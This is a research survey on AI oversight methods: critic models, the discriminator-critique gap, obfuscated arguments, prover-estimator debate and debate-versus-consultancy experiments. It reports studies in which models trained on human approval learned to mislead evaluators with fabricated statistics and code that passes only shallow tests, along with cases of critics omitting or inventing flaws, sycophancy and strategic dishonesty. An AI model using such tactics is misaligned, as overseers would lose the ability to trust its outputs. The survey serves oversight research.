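As described earlier, CriticGPT without the search tended to leave out error types that were rare among the planted bugs, which is one sign of learned omission. It started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT, so it could probably have described some of these errors. It likely left them out because comments on rare errors seldom had a chance to earn a reward. McAleese and colleagues did not report whether the omitted errors were also harder to explain.

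### Recognizing a flaw and explaining it

When a critic doesn't mention a flaw, its critique doesn't show whether it missed the flaw or noticed it and left it out. To separate the two cases, Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to recognize poor answers with its ability to explain what is wrong with them. These abilities can differ in people, who can tell cats from dogs at a glance but would struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog.

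The comparison needs a common scale, since one ability produces a score and the other a piece of text. Saunders and colleagues used each ability to choose among answers to the same question, then measured how good the chosen answers were:

1. For the generator (G), they took a single answer from the model.
2. For the discriminator (D), they sampled N answers and kept the one that the model considered least likely to contain a flaw.
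3. For the critique (C), they sampled N answers and had the model criticize each one. A person judged whether each critique was valid and how severe the flaw was, and they kept the answer with the least severe valid criticism.

The main experiments used N = 2. One measure was how often people preferred the chosen answer to an ordinary one from the same model, with ties counting as half. Choosing at random gives 50%. No method can score above 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% for two answers, because half the time the better answer is compared with itself, which counts as a tie.

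The discriminator-critique gap is the result for D minus the result for C. If the discriminator's choices won 62% of comparisons and the critiques' choices 57%, the gap would be 5 points. A positive gap suggests that the model recognizes some poor answers but cannot show a person why they are poor.

Saunders and colleagues found that models were better at recognizing poor summaries than at explaining their flaws. Larger models improved at both, so the gap stayed roughly constant across model sizes.

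Among the synthetic tasks, the gap was positive for 3-SAT, a puzzle that involves finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. It was negative for addition, alphabetical sorting and RACE, a set of reading-comprehension questions. The gap may have shrunk as models grew on most of these tasks, but on RACE it moved the other way.

A negative gap seems odd, since a model that can explain a flaw should also be able to recognize it. It arises partly because a person or a program checks the critique in the third step. In an addition task, for example, the model can guess that a certain digit is wrong, and a program then confirms or rejects the guess. The discriminator has to judge the answer without such a check. Saunders and colleagues suspect that the negative gaps would turn positive if the model had to judge its own critiques, but they did not test this.

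Other features of the method could also exaggerate the gap. A discriminator may recognize the style of a labeler whose summaries often contain flaws and mark a summary down without noticing any flaw in it. The model also wrote only one critique per answer in the main experiments. When people saw eight critiques of each answer and went by the most serious valid one, their choices improved but still fell short of the discriminator's. Part of the original gap evidently came from sampling too few critiques.

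For summaries, human raters also supplied the ground truth, so neither the discriminator nor the critic gets credit for rejecting a summary with a flaw that raters consistently miss.

### Choosing the answer with the mildest criticism

Silence about some flaws matters more when developers select strongly for answers that attract little criticism. Saunders and colleagues used critiques to choose among two, four or eight summaries. Choosing among four was consistently better than choosing among two, but choosing among eight was no better than choosing among four, and possibly worse. The results were noisy, and the gains did not grow with model size.

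The following invented example shows how a real decline could arise. Suppose 50% of answers have a serious flaw that the critic can explain. Another 45% are sound, but the critic finds a true nitpick in them. The last 5% have a serious flaw that it cannot explain, and raters reject whatever else it says about them. Choosing the answer with the mildest accepted criticism then gives these results:

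| Answers to choose from | Chosen answer is sound | Chosen answer has an unexplained flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 5% |
| 2 | 65% | 10% |
| 4 | 75% | 19% |
| 8 | 66% | 34% |
| 16 | 44% | 56% |

When there are few answers to choose from, the critiques mostly remove those with obvious flaws. As the number of answers grows, it becomes likely that at least one has an unexplained flaw, and that answer is chosen because nobody has accepted a complaint about it.

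Training an answer model on labels from raters who use critiques could have a similar effect. In a passage they mark as highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues consider a model that can write good answers but cannot always explain why a worse one is worse. Raters who depend on its critiques would not reward the model for avoiding the worse answer. The researchers therefore want critics to be at least as good at explaining flaws as the answer model is at avoiding them, and their more ambitious goal is to close the discriminator-critique gap.

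### The contrary result from CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues also trained discriminators, which predicted whether someone had planted a bug in a piece of code. They added a large amount of other good and bad code to the training data to make these models as accurate as possible. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug around 54% of the time.

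The researchers tentatively concluded that training a discriminator was not enough to find out what a model knows, and they left the gap for future work. Their result shows that a critic can describe flaws that a discriminator misses, but not how often a discriminator detects flaws that a critic leaves out. If a discriminator fails on 10 of 100 buggy programs and critics catch the bug in 5 of those, we still don't know how many bugs the critics leave out in the other 90.

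The earlier measurements also don't show whether training on rater approval makes a critic withhold flaws it can detect. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic by imitation, so the gap they measured reflects what a model fails to explain before it is rewarded for pleasing raters. They also acknowledge that a model may be unable to put some problems into words, in which case the gap could remain large however the model is trained.

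A more direct test would compare copies of a critic saved before and after training on approval, using answers with known flaws. Researchers could ask each copy whether an answer is flawed, let it write its own critique, and then have it comment on the faulty passage. If the trained copy still recognizes the flaw and can explain it on request, but mentions it less often in its own critiques, training has taught it to stay silent. If approval is the cause, the drop should be largest for flaws that raters seldom accept.

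Some later work touches on how recognizing a flaw differs from explaining it, but does not measure that difference. *RealCritic* (2025) describes an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, that counts a critique as high quality whenever its verdict on the answer is correct. A critic can therefore score well while giving the wrong reason. *Critique-RL* (2025) gives an example of a critic that detected an error after one stage of training but offered a useful suggestion only after a second stage. Among 600 critiques that had helped a model correct a wrong answer, 96.2% gave the right verdict. That sample excludes critiques that failed to help, so it cannot show how often the critic said too little.

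### Flaws that nobody can locate

Some flaws are hard to explain because nobody knows where they are. Barnes and Christiano (*Debate update*, 2020) ran into this when they tested debates between people in front of human judges. On physics questions, a debater defending the wrong answer could often build a long argument that both debaters knew was faulty, though neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

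Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but nobody is known to have found its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that it has none. The debater splits this into two claims, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. At least one of these is false, but an opponent who could reliably tell which one to attack could keep narrowing the range until they had factored the number.

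Barnes and Christiano don't expect this case to cause trouble, since the honest debater could explain to the judge why nobody would find a factor even if one existed. They worry more about ordinary-looking arguments. To build one, a debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. The debater argues for the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the argument is likely to contain a substantial false claim, and the debater need not know which one.

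A judge can't distrust an argument just because it is long, since honest arguments can also depend on many steps. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, at most one of which is wrong. A judge who checks ten random steps will miss the error in 90% of faulty arguments. If the judge initially gave the argument a 50% chance of being correct, finding no error in those ten steps raises this only to about 53%.

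Suppose a critic can tell that one of an answer's 100 steps is wrong, but not which one. It could truthfully say so, but raters would have good reason to reject the comment, since it gives them nothing to check and could be written about any long answer. The critic would then learn to leave such comments out. It might be rated higher if it picked a step and invented a specific error in it. OpenAI's format also discourages vague objections, because it attaches every comment to a quoted passage. McAleese and colleagues note that complex bugs can be spread across many lines and may be hard to locate or explain, but they did not investigate such bugs.

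### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a method in which the critic doesn't have to locate the flaw. One model, the prover, defends an answer such as a program it has written. The other, the estimator, has a role like that of a code reviewer. The debate works as follows:

1. The prover divides its claim into subclaims.
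2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it considers too high or too low. This becomes the next claim to divide.
4. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

The prover gains points when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's error, and the estimator loses the same number. An error means that the estimator's probability for a claim doesn't fit the probabilities it then gives for the subclaims or, in the last round, the person's judgment. Later rounds are worth more, so an honest prover that eventually exposes an error can recover whatever it lost earlier.

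Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can tell which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the same way, the next estimate is off by about 1 point. The prover gains very little by hiding the flaw, even though the estimator never finds it. In the older kind of debate, the critic would have to pick the false subclaim and would be right one time in ten.

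Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the average gain from lying small without needing much more computation than the prover. But the procedure the proof uses to construct the estimator can't be run in practice because it needs the true answers. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

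An honest prover can be sure of winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of published studies find effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ = 4. For a proof that needs all 100 of its steps, ρ = 100.

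The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ^d, where d is the number of rounds. Three rounds would take about 64 debates for the drug example and about a million for the proof. To guard against flaws nobody can locate, the method rejects any answer whose only available argument is too fragile, so it also rejects some correct answers. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs that a computer can verify. Their 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem caused by how they had defined stability.

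Discussing *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should greatly change people's views on obfuscated arguments. She thought the method did not solve her original examples. To her, the difficulty had always been accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated, since a judge can avoid being fooled by rejecting anything suspicious. Irving added that the prover and estimator need similar knowledge, because a much stronger prover may be able to hide things from the estimator.

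Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report what they describe as the first full test of prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning. They trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model on questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. Either the prover learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, or the debates became uninformative. Guan and Hou argue that the small scale does not fully explain the failure and that training may not find the honest strategies the theory describes. They also changed the rewards, training the estimator to match the verdicts of stronger AI models rather than to win points from the prover. Because most people who read the passages could answer the questions, the test provides little evidence about flaws that nobody can locate.

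The method also relies on the person who judges the last claim. Charlie Steiner, another participant in the discussion, asked what would happen if people consistently rated negative-sounding claims as improbable. Irving agreed that systematic bias could break the method. A prover could then steer the debate towards a claim that people misjudge, and the estimator might be rewarded more for predicting their mistake than for giving the true probability.

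## Has training on approval been shown to make models mislead their evaluators?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* reports the main experiment on this question, in which researchers trained models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, rather than to act as critics. In the reading task, the model also had to argue for its answer. A critic argues against someone else's answer, but it too earns its reward by writing text that a rater may believe without checking. The trained models won more approval without becoming noticeably more accurate, and people became worse at spotting their mistakes. Other researchers later examined the code and found faults that cast doubt on the reading results in particular.

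### Two tasks with known answers

The reading task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens. Each question had two options, the correct answer and the most popular wrong one. Several readers with no time limit had determined the correct answer. The programming task used APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

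The researchers fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on example solutions, then optimized them with PPO, the algorithm OpenAI used for CriticGPT. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments from that task, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users enter prompts and compare two models' answers.

For programming, the researchers did not have enough human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people usually tried only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests in the benchmark. People's verdicts correlated with this rule (0.59) almost as well as with one another (0.63), and better than with whether the program was actually correct (0.49).

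Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. The 35 people who evaluated answers to reading questions had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. The 10 who evaluated programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Reward signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
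|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved, measured on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. It rose by about 24 percentage points in both reading experiments and by 18 in programming, while the model's correctness barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training.

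Judging by the table, the extra approval also went to wrong outputs. Evaluators err by approving wrong outputs or rejecting correct ones, so if correctness did not change at all, the increase in approved wrong outputs is half the sum of the increases in approval and in the error rate. For programming this is (14.3 + 14.4)/2, or about 14 points, which is essentially all the additional approval. With the task-specific reward model, approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points and approvals of correct ones fell by 5.

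Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the evaluators in the two reading experiments and for 90% of those in the programming experiment. The programming evaluators also spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so careless or gullible evaluators do not explain the result. With only ten evaluators, though, the increase in the programming experiment's error rate was barely significant (p = 0.049).

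The researchers also trained models on true correctness and repeated the evaluation on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval and the false positive rate rose much less than before. So the models became that misleading because reinforcement learning rewarded an imperfect substitute for correctness, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

### What made the wrong answers convincing

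In the reading task, models invented evidence both before and after training, but the inventions became more believable. Before training, some were nonsensical or had little to do with the answer. After training, one model defended a wrong answer about open-access journals with made-up economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the "statement and statistics" as a reason to agree. The trained models were also better at choosing real passages that seemed to support a wrong answer. A critic could similarly attach a quotation that doesn't support its comment.

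Training also made the arguments more consistent. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which alerted evaluators to the mistake. The trained model defended the same option throughout, and its reasoning errors were harder to see.

In programming, the trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's typically failed the first. In one pair, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the starting model's passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests. The trained model also used fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on tests, which the model had learned to pass. Its programs also contained fewer of the mistakes evaluators look for first,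 such as reading past the end of a list.

The researchers tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval, although probes of this kind can almost perfectly detect flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them.

### What the reward model could not see

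Chandna, Fluri and Carroll made the criticism in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (2026). They had planned to build on the experiment and began by rerunning the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model. As in the original, the reward model's score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each trained model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions, regardless of the story. The fine-tuned model supplied with the original code already answered B 88.5% of the time.

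This led them to the code, where they found that the reward model was never given the story. It scored each argument using only the question, the two options and the argument. A table in the original paper omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the answer model's inputs, even though that model was given part of the story. Readers could therefore hardly have noticed that the reward model worked without it.

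The answer model saw only the beginning of each story because the code cut prompts to a few hundred tokens, although the model could have read about 4,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. A model that guessed on these questions and answered all the others correctly would score about 56 or 57%. The starting model already scored about 52%, so training could raise its accuracy only slightly, though it could still make its arguments much more persuasive.

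The successful training on true correctness complicates this explanation. If that run used the same shortened stories, the stories or the answer options must have contained some useful clues. Rewarding correctness then made the model use those clues, whereas a reward model without the story could not detect whether an answer relied on them.

A reward model without access to the story corresponds to a checking rate of zero in the earlier model of checking. The answer model usually could not have known which argument was true, even if the reward had favoured the truth.

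Chandna and colleagues found milder problems in the programming task. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs that people find hard to read. They did not rerun this experiment, but they did not expect these limits to explain most of the result. The programming result is therefore less damaged than the other result, but it rests on ten evaluators, and its reward was a rule the original researchers wrote to imitate human testing, not a model trained on human ratings.

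### The corrected experiment

Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the full story available to both the answer model and the reward model. Llama 2 could not read texts that long, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also asked the model to reason before answering, whereas the original model gave its answer first and then defended it. Their prompts added a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and told the reward model not to trust unverified ones. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward model's score increased, compared with a final accuracy of about 50% in the original experiment.

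They had changed several things at once, so they ran another version that kept the new model and prompts but shortened the stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which is good evidence that access to the story is what let the model learn to answer correctly.

The study by Chandna and colleagues is weaker evidence about what caused the reward hacking, which they define as a rising score with falling accuracy. They did not see it even in the version with missing information, so the missing information was not enough to cause it, and the older model or the original prompts must have contributed. Their summary contradicts this result by attributing the reward hacking entirely to the missing information.

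Chandna and colleagues' definition also leaves out human approval, which rose in the original experiment while correctness stayed about the same. A model could remain at chance and still write more convincing arguments for its wrong answers. Only a human evaluation would show whether people believed those arguments, and they did not run one. They also tested only one of the three reward signals, partly because each run needed eight high-end GPUs for about three days.

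No published study appears to have repeated the human evaluation with the faults corrected, but other papers still cite the original result as established. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026), for example, cites it as showing that RLHF can make outputs more convincing without making them more accurate, and does not mention the missing stories.

### Was the missing information realistic?

The original researchers replied that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information to imitate people who have too little time to check every answer against a long document. They also noted that common training software cuts off long inputs, and that they had never instructed the trained model to deceive people or rewarded it for doing so. They described it as a "model organism", one that researchers set up to show a problem so that they can study it.

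They pointed out that judges in an earlier study of debate were not shown the whole story either. But Chandna and colleagues note that those judges had other help, including a tool that verified quotations and, in some conditions, an opposing debater. Chandna and colleagues also object that the paper never mentions the restriction, although it attributes its effect to "standard, innocuous practices".

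The reply identifies a real problem, because raters often judge things they have no time to verify, but the experiment exaggerates it. The reward model could not check anything against the passage, whereas even the evaluators with three minutes could look up a quotation in it. A more realistic substitute for a hurried rater would catch some false claims and miss others.

The criticism also does not overturn the finding that models trained against a scorer that could not see the story became better at fooling people who could see it. Chandna and colleagues expect the reported effects to be inflated, but they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. It remains uncertain how strong the effect is when both the model and the scorer have enough information during training to get the answer right.

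### When is a critic's rater in the same position?

The effect of training a critic on approval depends on whether the critic and the scorer can each find out if a comment is true.

| | Scorer can check the comment | Scorer cannot check the comment |
|---|---|---|
| Critic can tell whether it is true | True comments earn more, and the critic can supply them | The more convincing comment earns more, whatever the critic knows |
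| Critic cannot tell whether it is true | The critic can learn to avoid kinds of comment that are usually false | The critic can improve only how convincing it is |

For most questions, the original reading experiment belongs in the bottom right cell and the corrected one in the top left. The version with shortened stories and new prompts also belongs in the bottom right. Accuracy in that version stayed near chance but did not fall, so the cell describes what training can improve, but training won't necessarily have that effect.

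In most of CriticGPT's training on planted bugs, the critic could see the code and the rater knew the bug. This may be one reason it came to hallucinate flaws less often. Its comment on the `Crypto` import was closer to a case where the critic can't see the evidence it needs, because the code does not show how the library is packaged.

A rater can also be able to check the truth in principle but not in practice. An average QuALITY passage would take about fifteen minutes to read once at 250 words a minute, and the evaluators had three minutes. A rater who receives a long report with six comments on it may have the same problem, and so may a rater who sees only one file when the comment concerns a function in another.

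Even if raters check every comment thoroughly, the reward model may not score comments accurately. A rater can run a program to see whether an alleged timing bug occurs, but the reward model's input is normally just the program and the comment. If true and false reports of timing bugs look alike in the text, they will get similar scores however accurate the ratings were. Careful rating therefore helps mainly with claims that the reward model can verify from its input.

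Experiments with AI scorers suggest that access to information matters. *ContextRL* (2026) collected 30,000 wrong responses that had passed as correct and had reward models judge them again. The more reference information the reward models received, the more of the errors they caught.

An evaluator with access to the relevant evidence can still be misled if it does not check that evidence. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), an AI judge graded responses against a list of criteria. As training went on, one model increasingly claimed that its responses met the criteria, even when the requested derivation or explanation was missing. The judge could give such responses high scores, although the omissions were visible in the text. The researchers told the judge not to reward these claims and to quote supporting text. In one regrading, removing credit where the quoted text was missing or empty lowered the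 average score further, from 0.422 to 0.404.

### Annotators and users

Chandna and colleagues distinguish between annotator feedback, from people who judge answers as a job, and user feedback, from people reacting to answers they receive. They say that user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people, but doubt that the disputed experiment shows much about standard training on annotator feedback. The two kinds of feedback partly overlap in that experiment, because Chatbot Arena's votes come from users judging answers to their own prompts.

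Much of the evidence on both kinds of feedback concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. To study how reward models contribute to it, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, wrote prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a previous one. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed scored higher on average than the corrections.

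They then used best-of-N to test whether this gap predicts how a model changes. Sampling more responses made the chosen one more likely to agree with the mistake on prompts where agreement scored higher, and less likely to on the others. This supports the earlier point that optimization amplifies whichever kind of output scores higher.

Their analysis also helps to predict how fast a critic might change. If a fraction p of its critiques are false, and false critiques score Δ higher than true ones on average, weak optimization of strength β changes the false fraction by about

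β · p(1 − p) · Δ

With β = 1 and Δ = 0.2, training would raise the share of false critiques by 5 percentage points if half were false at the start, but by only 0.4 points if 2% were. If a critic rarely invents flaws, training will therefore make it do so only slightly more often at first, even when raters believe the invented flaws.

Even when true critiques score higher on average, strong optimization can favor false ones. Suppose all true critiques score 1, while 99% of false ones score 0 and 1% score 6, so false critiques average only 0.06. Under the exponential weighting described earlier, the group with the higher average of e^(βr) gains share, where r is the score. At β = 0.5, that average is 1.65 for true critiques and 1.19 for false ones. At β = 1, it is 2.72 for true critiques and 5.02 for false ones, because of the few false critiques that score 6. A developer who compared only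 average scores would not detect this reversal.

Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that sycophancy is worse when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a response that confirms it. A similar preference probably helped in CriticGPT's training, since contractors would favour critiques that confirmed what they already knew about the planted bug.

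One comparison found no clear link between preference training and dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared six models, some trained only on example answers and some also on preferences. The models trained on preferences gave faked answers slightly less often, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.44). With so few models, the comparison could also have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

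*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) found that sycophantic agreement fell about tenfold from Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B, which have the same base model but different later training. Sycophantic agreement rose 3.6-fold from Mistral 7B to Zephyr 7B, a version of Mistral trained directly on preferences. In both pairs, the internal components that the study links to sycophancy and lying changed very little. Neither comparison isolates the effect of human approval, so the results mainly show that sycophantic agreement depends on the details of the later training.

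The clearest incident involving user feedback is OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update in April 2025. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account that attributes such problems to overweighting short-term preference signals. The incident shows that the problem can reach a widely used product, but not how much user feedback contributed or how often the model made false claims.

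Critics could also learn from users, for example if a developer rewarded a code-review model whenever programmers accepted its comments. If programmers tend to believe their own code is correct, they may reject valid comments more often than an independent rater would. The critic could then learn to overlook real flaws instead of inventing false ones.

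## Does an opponent make persuasion favour the truth?

A critic trained on rater approval makes its case to the rater without an opponent. Oversight researchers study a similar arrangement called consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, an opponent argues for the other answer and gains whatever the first speaker loses, so the opponent can gain by exposing a convincing but false claim.

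A critic differs from a consultant in two ways. Experimenters assign a consultant a side to argue, and that side is usually correct half of the time. Developers always ask a critic for a flaw, so whether it argues for the truth depends on the answer. If 70 of 100 answers are sound, a critic that has to object to all of them argues the wrong side 70 times. A critic also faces some opposition, because the rater reads the answer too, but the answer was written before the critique and so contains no reply to it.

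Debate rests on an assumption, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, put as "it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie". Whether that is so depends on the judge. Take the rater from the earlier model of checking, who approves unchecked true comments with probability a_T = 0.5 and false ones with probability a_F = 0.8. Suppose an opponent now replies to every comment, and the reply changes an approving rater's mind with probability q_T if the comment is true and q_F if it is false. The comments then keep their approval with these probabilities:

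true comment: a_T(1 − q_T)

false comment: a_F(1 − q_F)

The true comment earns more when (1 − q_F)/(1 − q_T) is less than a_T/a_F, which is 0.625 here.

| Share of approved true comments that replies defeat | Share of approved false comments that replies must defeat |
|---|---|
| 0% | more than 37.5% |
| 20% | more than 50% |
| 40% | more than 62.5% |
| 60% | more than 75% |

If an opponent is equally good at discrediting true and false comments, it lowers the approval of both, and a false comment that was ahead stays ahead. For example, when a critic correctly points out that the /safedir function also opens files in /safedir_backup, the answer model could reply that no such directory exists on the server. The rater can't check this from the code, and even if it were true, the function would still be unsafe, but it sounds like a good reason to ignore the comment.

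### Training to persuade, with and without an opponent

In 2024, Khan, Hughes and colleagues published early evidence in favour of debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their debaters argued about stories that the judge could not read. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive by sampling several speeches and keeping the most convincing one, judges picked the right answer more often. The researchers did not train the models to debate, and the trend was unclear for debaters as strong as GPT-4.

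Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) did train their debaters, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and hard questions from the QuALITY reading benchmark. The model debated a copy of itself, with two speeches per debater. The judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. At each turn the researchers sampled two speeches, estimated how confident the judge would end up in the debater's side after each, and trained the model towards the speech with the higher estimate. The reward did not use the correct answer. Consultants received the same kind of training without an opponent.

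| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate, before and after training | 31% → 67% | 36% → 50% |
| Judge accuracy | up 4 points | no clear change |
| Words quoted from the story | up 96% | down 70% |
| Correlation of win rates with those before an untrained judge | 0.98 | 0.51 |

The win rates cannot be compared across columns, because a debater wins against other versions of itself and a consultant wins when the judge believes it. The fall in the consultant's quotations was barely significant. The last row suggests that the consultant learned tricks that worked mainly on the judge it trained against, while the debater's methods also worked on GPT-4o.

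In consultancy, where the persuader has no opponent, the judge was right 68% of the time, averaged over the stages of training. If accuracy was the same at the start and the end, the judge's belief in correct consultants rose from 54% to 68% of the time and its belief in incorrect ones from 18% to 32%, a gain of 14 points for both. A critic with that record would do harm, because among 100 answers of which 70 are sound, the judge would reject about 4 more flawed answers and about 10 more sound ones.

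Most of debate's advantage apparently came from the judge reading a case for each side, and surprisingly little came from refutation. When Arnesen and colleagues averaged the judge's verdicts on two separate consultants, one for each answer, accuracy rose from 68% to 72%. It rose to 75% when the judge read both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's argument. Debate reached 77%. Judges were as accurate when each debater gave one speech, with no chance to reply, as when each gave two.

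The opponent may have mattered more during training. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks weaker next to a speech with better evidence, so a debater has more reason to find evidence than a consultant does. The growth in quotations fits this explanation, but a gain of 4 points for one small model on one task only modestly supports a general method.

### What people do with one adviser or two

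Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, compared debate with advice from a single consultant. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims from a fact-checked collection were true. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, and had relevant sources to cite. Judges gave a verdict before and after three rounds in which they could ask questions. The researchers ran 448 sessions of each kind.

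| Judges' prior views | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The overall 10-point difference in final accuracy is unlikely to be due to chance. The 4.7-point difference among sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2), and a test of whether debate's advantage depended on prior views was also inconclusive (p = 0.13). For claims about climate change, the researchers used only AI judges.

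The sessions in which a consultant contradicted the judge's initial verdict come closest to what a critic does. Judges switched in 75% of these sessions when the consultant was right and in 51% when the consultant was wrong. Consultants were clearly more persuasive when they were right, but accuracy still fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Judges had initially been right in 140 of the 223 sessions, and the correct verdicts they abandoned outnumbered the wrong ones they corrected. At these rates of switching, a consultant who always disagrees improves accuracy only if judges start out wrong more than 40% of the time.

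The same arithmetic applies to a critic that objects to every answer. If raters would otherwise approve all the answers, and they believe true and false objections at the rates in this experiment, the critic improves the labels only when more than 40% of the answers are flawed. Raters who can check the code should do better than people judging claims about masks and vaccines. But such a critic would not be useful just because raters believed its true objections 24 percentage points more often than its false ones.

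An opponent mainly prevented damage. Among mainstream judges, 22.9% of consultancies turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, obtained a similar result on little-known scientific and technical developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = 0.028) but showed no real change after consultancy (51.3% to 48.8%).

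These percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people. The two groups' final accuracies differ by about 9 points, little more than one standard error, so the case for debate here depends on how much the judges improved rather than on their final accuracy. Judgments that are 57.6% accurate on two-option questions would also make poor labels. In a further experiment, judges read a debate and then answered a different question about the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as a benefit that transfers, but the change was not statistically significant.

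Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and seemed to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the decline may be noise (p = 0.068). The best human result came from a weighted vote among several judges, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. But when judges discussed a debate in panels that the researchers class as non-diverse, a minority with the correct answer gave it up more often than a minority with a wrong answer adopted the correct one, even though the correct minority reported more confidence. More diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

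### When the judge can see the evidence

When the judge can't see the story, a debater who quotes from it supplies evidence as well as argument. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when judges can read the passage, which suggests that part of the gain in earlier experiments came from retrieving evidence. Raters of critiques can normally see the code or text, so experiments where judges can see the evidence are the better guide.

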